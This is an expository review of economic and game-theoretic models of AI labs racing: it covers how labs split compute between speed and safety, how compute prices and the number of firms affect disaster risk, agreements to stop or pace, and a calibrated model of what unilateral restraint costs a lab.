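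These gains depend on the rival seeing and believing the commitment before choosing its own level of safety. The worse figures apply if the lab moves a tenth of its compute to safety without the rival knowing, or if the rival suspects that the lab will abandon its commitment near the end of the race.

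## Splitting a fixed budget between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues assigned each lab's capability at random. Real labs buy much of their capability as compute, which they can also use for safety experiments. In some later models, each lab therefore divides a budget between speed and safety. Researchers can use these models to study whether cheaper compute makes a race safer, and whether it matters how many labs share that compute.

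### How labs divide their compute

Jensen and colleagues let each lab buy as much compute as it likes at a given price. Write *P* for the compute it uses to improve performance and *S* for the compute it uses for safety. Its performance is

*p* = *B* × *P*^*β*

and its safety is

*s* = *A* × *S*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, while *α* and *β* set how quickly the returns diminish. If *β* is ½, a lab needs four times the compute to double its performance. The last parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the lab also does more safety work. If *θ* is zero or negative, there is little or no safety tax. Jensen and colleagues suggest this might be true of self-driving cars, because few people would buy an unsafe one.

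A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance, as in the memoryless patent race. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a shared disaster, whether or not it wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses *d*.

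Many experiments support the formula for performance, but Jensen and colleagues had far less evidence that safety follows a similar one. They also couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they had a computer find the Nash equilibrium for many combinations of parameters. Their results held for every combination they tested but haven't been proven in general.

Suppose two equal labs have an *α* and *β* of ½, a *θ* of 1, and nothing to lose in a disaster except the prize. If *A* is 18 and *B* is 1, each lab spends 80% of its compute on performance and 20% on safety. Each lab then has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the total risk of disaster is 19%.

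If the restrained lab moves a tenth of its compute from performance to safety, for a split of 70 to 30, while its rival changes nothing, the restrained lab's chance of winning drops from 50% to 48.3% and the total risk drops to 17.0%. Its expected winnings fall by only 1%, because the prize is now more likely to survive. The rival's expected winnings rise by 6%.

### Who should get cheap compute

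Governments and cloud companies can influence this race by changing the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues find that when two equal labs pay the same price, lowering it makes the race more dangerous if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and safer if *θ* is smaller. This is because a lab that doubles both kinds of compute multiplies its safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). In the example, if both labs doubled everything they bought, the total risk would fall from 19% to 16.4% with a *θ* of 0.5, but rise to 22.0% with a *θ* of 1.5. A tax on chips therefore helps only if safety gets harder fast enough as systems improve, and nobody has measured whether it does.

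The price of compute can also differ between labs. Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example of a cloud company offering special terms. They find that if one lab's compute is cheap enough, the risk of disaster falls almost to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount may increase the risk. The near-zero risk assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so a lab that is sure to win has no reason to improve its performance further.

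If one lab gets more performance out of the same compute, *θ* determines which lab is the better choice for a moderate discount. When *θ* is high, it is better to help the more productive lab, since a longer lead takes some pressure off it. But when *θ* is very high, it may be best to give no discount. When *θ* is low, it is better to help the weaker lab, because both labs are willing to invest in safety and helping the leader mainly pushes the weaker lab to cut corners.

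Giving a more careful lab cheaper compute often doesn't make the race safer. Suppose, in the example, that a disaster would make lab A lose 1 on top of the prize, which is also worth 1, while lab B would still lose only the prize. The table shows the equilibrium when neither lab gets a discount and when one of them pays half price.

| Who pays half price | A's chance of winning | A's own risk | B's own risk | Total risk |
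|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| A, the careful lab | 55% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| B, the less careful lab | 39% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 15.1% |

When A gets the discount, B falls behind and takes more risks to keep up, while A, which was already careful, becomes only slightly more careful. When B gets it, B can be safer, and A doesn't give up much safety to catch up. The differences are small, and Jensen and colleagues find that they can reverse when *θ* is high, for example if compute is expensive or safety work is very productive.

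A very large discount on compute for A lowers the total risk, but nearly 13% would remain even if A's compute were almost free. A disaster would deprive B only of a prize it will almost certainly not win, so B never becomes very careful. For the risk to fall to zero, B would also have to stand to lose more than the prize in a disaster.

A lab might instead be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the other lab thinks safety is extremely easy, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful lab is always the better choice. If the labs' beliefs are closer together, helping the careful lab may not be better. The result also fails when the loser can cause a disaster, presumably because the overconfident lab is still dangerous after losing.

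### The same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the effect of having more firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. According to the abstract, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra labs usually raised the risk, and Gan's calibrated model, discussed later, estimates the size of the effect.

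A simpler model than theirs can show why this might happen. Suppose that identical firms split the pool equally, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. Only the winner can cause doom. The risk is 50% if the winner spends everything on speed, and it falls in proportion to the share spent on safety. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm loses 4 if doom occurs.

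| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Risk of doom | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 65% | 32% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 35% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 73% | 36% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 78% | 39% | −1.0 |

With more firms, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. A little extra speed also benefits it less, but this benefit shrinks more slowly than the risk from carelessness. For *n* firms, the benefit is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*² and the risk to 1/*n*. The ratio of benefit to risk is therefore proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is ½ with two firms and 0.9 with ten.

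Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the simpler model, that size is between four and five firms. With five, each firm expects to lose 0.2 and would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm dropped out, the other four would continue, and the one that left would expect to lose 1.4. Doom would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda also gives this explanation in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

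Neither their abstract nor the Harris School's account gives a number for the critical size in the real market. The critical size matters for policy because giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at that size. The Harris School reports that extra resources may make firms safer when there are few of them, which implies that they make doom more likely above the critical size. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but raise it in a small one. For Jensen and colleagues, the effect of cheap compute depended on how hard safety is, whereas here it depends on how many firms are competing.

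A lab that slows down loses little in the simpler model. If one of three firms gives up a tenth of its speed and the others don't react, its chance of winning falls to 31.0%, as in the memoryless patent race, and its expected payoff falls by less than 2%. Each rival's expected payoff rises by 12%. In the full model, a firm that can credibly commit to slowing down may gain from it, because its rivals' best response is to slow down too. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model implied the same for two evenly matched labs.

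A firm that can't make such a commitment might ask the government for a rule instead. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule reduces the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. He and his colleagues also find that a cautious public project could sometimes help, even though it adds a competitor. According to the school's account, the project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

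### When more rivals make labs more careful

Polborn, one of these three economists, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of labs a year earlier. In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a single lab takes no risk, two labs are the most dangerous number, and adding more makes the race safer.

In Polborn's model, labs choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster that hits everyone. Polborn compares this to early nuclear weapons. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated, because they had assumed that one of the isotopes in its fuel was almost inert.

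The risk depends on the loosest restriction that any lab chooses, so a lab that is more careful than its rivals doesn't lower the risk and becomes less likely to win. In equilibrium, all labs choose the level of restriction set by the lab that wants the prize most, even if the others care much less about winning.

Let the disaster cost each lab 1, let *V* be the prize, and let *m* be decisiveness, here the power to which a technology's strength is raised to give its odds of winning. If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, then with *N* labs the odds of a disaster are

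*mV*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *V*)).

The table applies this formula to a prize worth a tenth of what a disaster would cost.

| Labs | Risk when *m* is 3 | Risk when *m* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every lab drops all its restrictions, since no lab can lower the risk alone. Even in the safest equilibrium, two labs accept a 42% risk for a small prize if a slight advantage is nearly certain to win it.

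The two models differ on the effect of adding rivals partly because they treat a careless lab that loses the race differently. In the simpler model with a fixed pool, a loser's carelessness does no harm, so adding rivals reduces both the benefit and the expected harm of carelessness. In Polborn's model, a lab that goes further than the others raises the risk whether it wins or not, and a disaster is about as bad for it with nine rivals as with one, so adding rivals mainly reduces the benefit. A new lab in Polborn's model also brings its own technology instead of taking resources from the others, and the only drawback of restrictions is a lower chance of winning.

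Polborn's result depends on the assumption that the prize is worth no more than the harm from a disaster. If the prize were worth ten times that harm, going from two labs to four would raise the risk of disaster from 56% to 62% when *m* is 3. Polborn considers the assumption mild, because most people would refuse a 50-50 gamble between any prize and a global catastrophe.

A more doubtful assumption is that all labs face the same unknown danger point, so a tenth lab as careful as the other nine adds no risk. If each lab could also have its own accidents, more labs would mean a higher chance of disaster, as in the example where two independent 10% risks combined to make 19%. Polborn's argument is stronger for a danger that all labs would meet at the same level of capability.

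One lab's extra restraint does very little here to reduce the risk of disaster. If one of two labs restrains its technology by a tenth more and the other doesn't follow, the more restrained lab's chance of winning falls to 42% at an *m* of 3, or 4% at an *m* of 30, and the risk of disaster doesn't change. Even if the rival saw the change and chose its best response, the risk at an *m* of 3 would fall only from 6.7% to 6.5%.

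### Spending better safety on more speed

A better safety technique can increase the risk of disaster, because a lab may respond by releasing a powerful system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a lab can release a weak system with a 5% risk of disaster or a strong one with a 16% risk. The strong system would raise its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and the lab values winning 40% as much as avoiding a disaster. It will therefore accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, so it releases the weak system. If researchers then reduce the strong system's risk to 14%, the lab releases that one instead, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 14%. To reduce the risk of disaster, the researchers would have to get the strong system's risk below 5%.

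*Safety Not Guaranteed* includes this effect, called risk compensation, in a model of a longer race between two states. In each period, a state can wait, deploy its most powerful technology or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely. Enmity again measures how much a state minds losing, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1.

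In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always use it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits in at least one equilibrium. Above 20%, in at least one equilibrium, both states wait at first and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that reduced the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make both states more reckless, and the race as a whole would become more dangerous.

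Better safety reduces the total risk once both states are already using their most powerful technology, because they have no riskier option left. They reach this point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to backfire between mild rivals, who were holding back, than between bitter ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by making the weaker version of the technology safer, which gives states a reason to prefer it. They might also delay sharing their results until they can make the powerful version much safer.

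A state that holds back alone does very badly. In the same example, suppose both states are at the second level of knowledge and the powerful version has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If both deploy it, each has a 42% chance of winning in that period. If one deploys the weaker version instead, it gets a turn only if its rival's attempt fails without causing a disaster, which happens 5% of the time. Its chance of winning falls to about 2%, and the risk of disaster in that period falls by half a percentage point.

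## Stopping and pacing when a disaster would hit every lab

In most of the models so far, labs decide once how careful to be and cannot respond to what a rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two labs watch and respond to each other in a race where a disaster would permanently end both labs' profits. They start from remarks made in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. A lab that stops in this model can never restart. In their other paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, labs can pause and resume while safety research catches up.

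### When to stop for good

Two labs develop at the same speed until they stop. Each lab's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A lab that has stopped keeps selling its existing models, but it earns less if its rival keeps developing.

The danger comes from development and depends only on the frontier, the capability of the more advanced lab. The hazard measures this danger as the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 0.2 a year means about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. The hazard drops to zero once both labs have stopped. It is as if the disaster would happen at some unknown level of capability, so any level the labs have passed without harm stays harmless.

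Consider a lab whose rival has just stopped at the same level. If it develops for one more day, all its later profits rise by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. It should stop as soon as

∂ log *π* / ∂*x* ≤ *λ*(*x*),

where *π* is its profit, *x* its capability and *λ* the hazard. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a little more development. The lab's discount rate drops out, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits.

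In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better models are worth more to customers, which raises profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. A lead also wins market share, and a lab one year ahead gets 73% of the market. For a lab level with its rival, this adds 0.5 to the gain from continuing alone, bringing it to 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, so it reaches 0.8 after about three and a half years. Neither lab continues past that point in any equilibrium.

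The two labs also never both stop very early. The frontier always reaches at least 1.9 years here, which is how far a lab would take it if its rival had never started. The table also shows where the two labs would do best to stop together. When both advance, their market shares don't change, so only the 0.3 counts as a gain.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
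| Best for the two labs together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit in any equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

With these numbers, both labs continue to the ceiling. A limit on the race therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and both labs would be better off under a common rule that stopped them after a year.

### Why neither lab passes the ceiling

The proof works backwards from the last lab still developing. Suppose B has stopped at or below the ceiling and A has just reached the ceiling. By the stopping test, A should stop too. Having a rival further behind doesn't increase A's gain from continuing, and beyond the ceiling that gain only shrinks relative to the hazard.

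Now suppose both labs are still developing when they reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees it at once. B is then the last lab still developing, so it stops too, which ends the danger and leaves A with half the market. If A continues instead, its best case is that B stands still, and continuing isn't worthwhile even then. B may also advance, which would cut A's profits and prolong the danger. A therefore prefers to stop, and so does B. The same argument applies to any number of labs, because each lab that stops knows all the others will follow.

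A lab may also want to stop well before the ceiling, even though its rival will carry on for a while. If a one-year lead were worth 95% of the market instead of 73%, the ceiling would rise to 5.5 years. But if both labs expect A to stop first, A does best to stop after about 3.9 years, according to a numerical solution of the model. B carries on for another four months and ends up with nearly three quarters of the market.

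A still expects about 12% more than if both had gone to the ceiling. B has less to gain from extending a comfortable lead than from breaking a tie, so when A stops early, B stops more than a year sooner than it otherwise would. B expects about 60% more than A, so each lab would like the other to stop first. The chance of disaster in this example falls from 98% to 89%, which is still very high.

### Finding out late

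The model so far assumes that each lab knows immediately when the other stops. In practice, a lab might take months to be sure that a rival has stopped training new models, and until then it won't respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before a lab learns that its rival has stopped.

Their example begins at a point where the labs should already have stopped. A lab's profits rise at a rate of 0.5 with its own development and fall at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard is 1 a year and the discount rate is 0.1 a year. The table gives each outcome's value in years of current profit. "Stops second" means the rival has just stopped and the lab continues until it finds out.

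| Average delay | Both race forever | Lab stops first | Lab stops second | Both stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10 |

With an average delay of one year, a lab that stops first does about four times as well as it would in an endless race, although its rival keeps going for a year on average. Stopping first is the better choice whenever the average delay is shorter than

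(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*),

where *α* is the gain from a lab's own development, *β* the loss from its rival's and *r* the discount rate. This comes to 15 years in the example. If the delay is any longer, there is an equilibrium in which both labs race until disaster strikes. Impatient labs tolerate less delay, and with a discount rate of 0.5 the limit would be three years. That is still much longer than a large lab could plausibly hide that it had stopped, so slow news alone doesn't explain an endless race at such a high hazard.

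The larger problem is that each lab does better by stopping second than by stopping first. Each would rather keep going and wait for news that the other has stopped, so both may pass the ceiling. Economists call this a war of attrition. Fast detection shortens it because a shorter delay reduces the advantage of stopping second, while each extra month of joint racing does about as much harm as before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay.

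### A rival that may never stop

A lab may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, whatever the evidence. Suppose the lab assigns probability *p* to its rival being willing to stop when stopping is profitable, and 1 − *p* to its rival racing forever. We keep the same example and set the average delay to two years.

If a lab stops and its rival never does, it gets 0.74 years of profit instead of the 1.18 it would get by racing, a loss of 0.44. Suppose the two labs are meant to stop on the same day. A lab that goes on until it has confirmation gets 5.45 if the rival did stop, compared with 10 if it had stopped on the day. It should therefore stop on the day if

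4.55 × *p* ≥ 0.44 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least 9%. Stopping first, with no agreed date, demands more trust. It is worth 3.24 if the rival is willing to follow, which is 2.07 more than racing, so *p* must be at least 17%.

When trust is below 9%, both labs race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both were willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, racing forever for certain is no longer an equilibrium, because either lab would gain by stopping first. Two willing labs might still fail to stop, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. If each lab thinks its rival is 50% likely to be willing, the chance is at most 4.4%.

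The thresholds are this low because racing is worth so little when labs expect a disaster within about a year. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a race would be certain unless labs put the chance that their rival is willing at 38% or more.

A modest improvement in monitoring could break an agreement to stop between labs that barely trust each other. Suppose *p* is just above 9%. If detection takes two years on average, the labs can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes fifteen months, each lab loses less by waiting for confirmation, so it would rather wait than stop on that date, and both race forever. It becomes worthwhile for a lab to stop first only when the average delay falls below about eight months.

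### Pausing while safety catches up

The hazard in this model vanishes when development stops, which makes stopping very attractive. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead let the hazard stay at the level the labs have reached. A lab that stops then avoids only further increases, so it compares its gain with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is how fast the hazard rises with development. In the market-share example, the ceiling disappears because this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for two labs that are level is always 0.8.

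The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also keeps the hazard going during a pause, but gives the labs a reason to wait. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the labs' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety line, which marks how much capability current safety methods can handle. Above the line, a disaster can strike even if neither lab is developing anything. Each lab can change its speed at any time, from 0, a full pause, to 1. A lab with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

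exp(*αA* − *βB*).

Here *α* is larger than *β*, so both labs earn more when they advance together.

Suppose two labs are level and exactly on the safety line. They can pace, which means advancing at speed *g* and staying safe, or they can race. In years of current profit, pacing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)),

and racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

The second formula assumes that the hazard *λ* is constant above the safety line. If the hazard grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

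For example, let *α* be 0.6, *β* 0.4, *r* 0.3 and *g* 0.5, so that safety advances half as fast as a racing lab. What the labs do depends on two cutoffs, a lower one of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.1 and an upper one of (1 − *g*)*α* = 0.3.

| Hazard above the safety line | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
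| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, the labs can't keep pacing. By racing, either lab can guarantee itself at least the value of an endless race, because its rival can't go any faster, and that is more than pacing offers. Between the cutoffs, both labs prefer pacing, but each should race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Above the upper cutoff, a lab with a lead would slow down even if its rival never did, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

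These equilibria assume that each lab looks only at current capabilities and the state of safety. If labs also take past behavior into account, they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. With a constant hazard, this works between the same two cutoffs. But cooperation isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, as it is in the middle row, both labs can earn more by delaying and taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

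Faster safety research favours pacing, because a lab gains less ground by racing when the safety line moves almost as fast as the lab can. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.12, and a hazard of 0.2 would rule out the all-out race.

### The leader's pause

In the pacing equilibrium, when one lab is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. If the leader is above the safety line and close enough to it, the leader pauses until either the safety line or the follower reaches it. If the safety line reaches the leader first, the leader advances with the line until the follower catches up, and then both pace. If the follower catches up first, both pause until the safety line reaches them.

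In the numerical example, A starts on the safety line with a lead equal to six months of full-speed development. If A paces while B races, B catches up in a year, and neither lab is in danger during that year. The table compares this with racing from the start, measured in years of A's current profit.

| Hazard | A races at once | A paces for a year, then both race | A paces for a year, then both pace |
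|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

At a hazard of 0.2, A benefits from the year of restraint if B then joins in, and loses about 8% if B doesn't. At a hazard of 0.4, A gains about 8% even if B races throughout, because a year without danger is worth more to A than its lead.

Restraint without a rival's cooperation is profitable only for a lab that controls the frontier. If two labs start level on the safety line and only one paces, the other becomes the frontier and the hazard begins at once. At a hazard of 0.2, the lab that keeps pacing alone gets 1.7 years of profit instead of 3.3. Even at 0.4, it gets 1.25 instead of 2.0.

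At a hazard of 0.2, a leader more than about sixteen months ahead would rather race forever than let its rival catch up, even if both would pace afterwards. A follower therefore has a reason to keep the gap small. Two level labs will pause if they are less than about ten months of full-speed development past the safety line, which means waiting up to nineteen months. If they are further past it, they give up on safety and race. With a hazard of 0.4, they would pause at up to nearly sixteen months past the line, because the greater danger makes waiting more worthwhile.

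When the hazard grows with distance from the safety line, the leader may race a little further before pausing. Fudenberg and Koh show a case where this beats pausing immediately. With a constant hazard, the leader either pauses at once or never does.

### Hidden models

In an extension of the model, labs deploy each new capability after a fixed lag. Until then, the capability is hidden from rivals and doesn't affect profits or risk. A lab that secretly breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival notices. If the lag is six months and safety advances at half the racing speed, the lab gains a three-month lead. Its rival then races too, but can't close the gap.

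Labs can sustain a pacing agreement under more secrecy when the hazard is higher. In the numerical example, with a hazard of 0.12, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is six months or less. With a hazard of 0.2, the lag can be as long as 2.9 years. At 0.3 or above, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because no lab would want to race even in secret. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the labs think racing is only slightly worse than pacing.

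Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a lab could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, track and report its internal progress. Labs could then use the reports to catch anyone who breaks an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues found such information often dangerous, but that is because labs in their model use it to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

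The extension assumes that a hidden model can do no harm. If it could, secret racing would endanger both the lab that built the model and its rival, before the rival could respond. Whether this would make secret racing more or less tempting depends on how much of the danger comes before deployment.

### More labs, slower labs and ageing models

Both models have only two labs. The proof of the ceiling also works for more, but the trust requirement becomes harder to meet, because the danger continues if even one lab keeps going. Suppose a lab needs to be 17% sure that all its rivals will follow. That is a modest requirement with one rival, but with four who decide independently, the lab needs to be 64% sure of each.

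The labs also have the same top speed. If the restrained lab could reach only nine tenths of it, it would do worse. When both labs start level on the safety line and race as fast as they can, with a hazard of 0.2, the restrained lab gets 2.8 years of profit instead of 3.3, a loss of 17%. Its rival gains 15%. The danger stays the same because the faster lab sets the frontier. Any research the restrained lab does with the other tenth doesn't reduce the danger either, since safety in the model advances at the same speed whatever the labs spend on it. If that research moved the safety line for everyone, the lab would recover some of its loss, and its rival would benefit too.

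In these models, both labs know the hazard and agree on it. Real labs may not, and disagreement can have the same effect as distrust. If A thinks the hazard is 0.05 and B thinks it is 0.2, A expects a higher payoff from racing than from pacing, so A won't slow down even if each lab can see clearly what the other is doing. On the other hand, the labs in these models count only their own lost profits. A lab that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace at any given hazard.

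The most important assumption for a company deciding whether to stop may be that profits survive a pause. In the example with delayed detection, stopping together was worth ten years of profit because customers kept buying the same models indefinitely. If revenue from models that nobody improved halved every eleven months, stopping together would be worth only 1.2 years of profit, no more than racing. Anthropic's reliance on its newest models is only weak evidence that revenue would fall that fast, because customers would have nothing newer to switch to if every lab stopped at once.

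## One lab slows down: a calibrated model

Fudenberg and Koh model two labs that can change speed at any time, with hazards chosen as illustrations. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models any number of labs, but each picks one speed at the start and keeps it. Gan takes the inputs largely from a published scenario of how fast and how dangerous advanced AI might become, so the model can express the losses from restraint in months and percentages.

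### Compute, arrival dates and shared risk

The race covers a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

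Research speed grows with the square root of research compute. If a lab spends a share *x* of its compute on capability research, it finishes after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

A lab that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

Each lab's chance of winning the prize then depends on the arrival dates through a logit contest. A lab that arrives at date *T* wins with probability proportional to exp(−*kT*), where *k* is decisiveness. Gan sets *k* at 0.075 a month, so a month's head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives second may still win, for example because customers can switch to a later model.

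The labs share the risk of disaster. Part of the risk comes from having a powerful model in use and grows with time, and the rest comes from training a stronger one and grows with progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A slower lab therefore has more knowledge at each stage but is exposed to that stage's danger for longer. In Gan's scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes the race safer. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

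### How fast the labs choose to go

Suppose *N* equal labs are racing and one considers arriving a month later. *V* now stands for the total hazard, over the whole takeoff and across all labs, that a month's delay by every lab would remove. If only one lab delays, it removes *V*/*N*, which raises every lab's chance of surviving by about that proportion.

The delay costs the lab *r*, the monthly rate at which it discounts future money. It also lowers the lab's chance of the prize, by *k* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). To compare this with the gain in safety, we have to express it as a share of everything the lab expects to own, which is its business plus one *N*th of the prize. If *p* is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, the loss comes to *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. The lab is content with its speed when the gain and the losses are equal:

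*V*/*N* = *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition for a Nash equilibrium,

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time, so a delay doesn't change any lab's chance of the prize, and the labs count the whole of *V*. Their joint payoff is highest where *V* = *r*.

The scenario has three labs, *r* is 0.25% a month, and the prize is worth three times as much as each lab's business, so *p* is one half. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would remove at least 8.25% of hazard, measured as if all three labs delayed. Under a common rule, 0.25% is enough. The table shows the results.

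| | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, arrival dates don't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes about nine tenths of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but this may overstate how much the contest matters. If each lab first counted all the harm from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the gap. Labs race this fast both because they want the prize and because they ignore two thirds of the danger they add.

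### What restraint costs the lab

Gan doesn't report how a small safety tax affects the lab that adopts it, but the effect can be calculated from the formulas. If the restrained lab cuts its research compute by a tenth, from 50% to 45% of the total, it arrives 0.6 months late and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 32.3%. If it instead works a tenth slower at every stage, it arrives 1.2 months late and its chance falls to 31.4%. A lab that arrives a year late has a 16.9% chance.

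The next table adds the effect on expected payoffs, counting the business, the prize, discounting and the risk of disaster. These figures are also calculated from Gan's formulas and don't appear in the paper. They assume that the two rivals don't change their speed.

| What the restrained lab does | Its payoff | Each rival's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a tenth of its research compute to customers | about 0% | +2% | 74.6% |
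| Moves a tenth of its research compute to safety | +12% | +14% | 72% |
| Slows down enough to arrive a year late | −6% | +44% | 68% |

The zero in the first row follows from the equilibrium. Each lab has already chosen the speed at which a little more delay would gain it as much in safety as it would lose in prize money and time, so a small delay barely changes its payoff. Even a year's delay, which halves the lab's chance of the prize, lowers its payoff by only 6%, because everyone becomes more likely to survive and receive a payoff at all.

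The gain in the second row is suspicious. It arises because Gan fixes every lab's safety share at 5%, which is less than a lab in the model would choose. Serving customers brings in no revenue in the model, so a lab free to choose would move that compute to safety. Real labs need that revenue, and by leaving it out, the model also leaves out the revenue loop.

The speed of the takeoff is another reason to doubt that the losses are this small. A lab with a tenth less research compute has covered only 84% of the capability scale when its rivals finish. It finishes about 18 days later, and a *k* of 0.075 implies that those days hardly matter. If a finished system could do something decisive in 18 days, *k* would have to be much higher.

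### Where the numbers come from

The length of the takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario and does not claim to have estimated them. Nobody has measured *k* either. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then finds the value of *k* that would lead them to choose that share.

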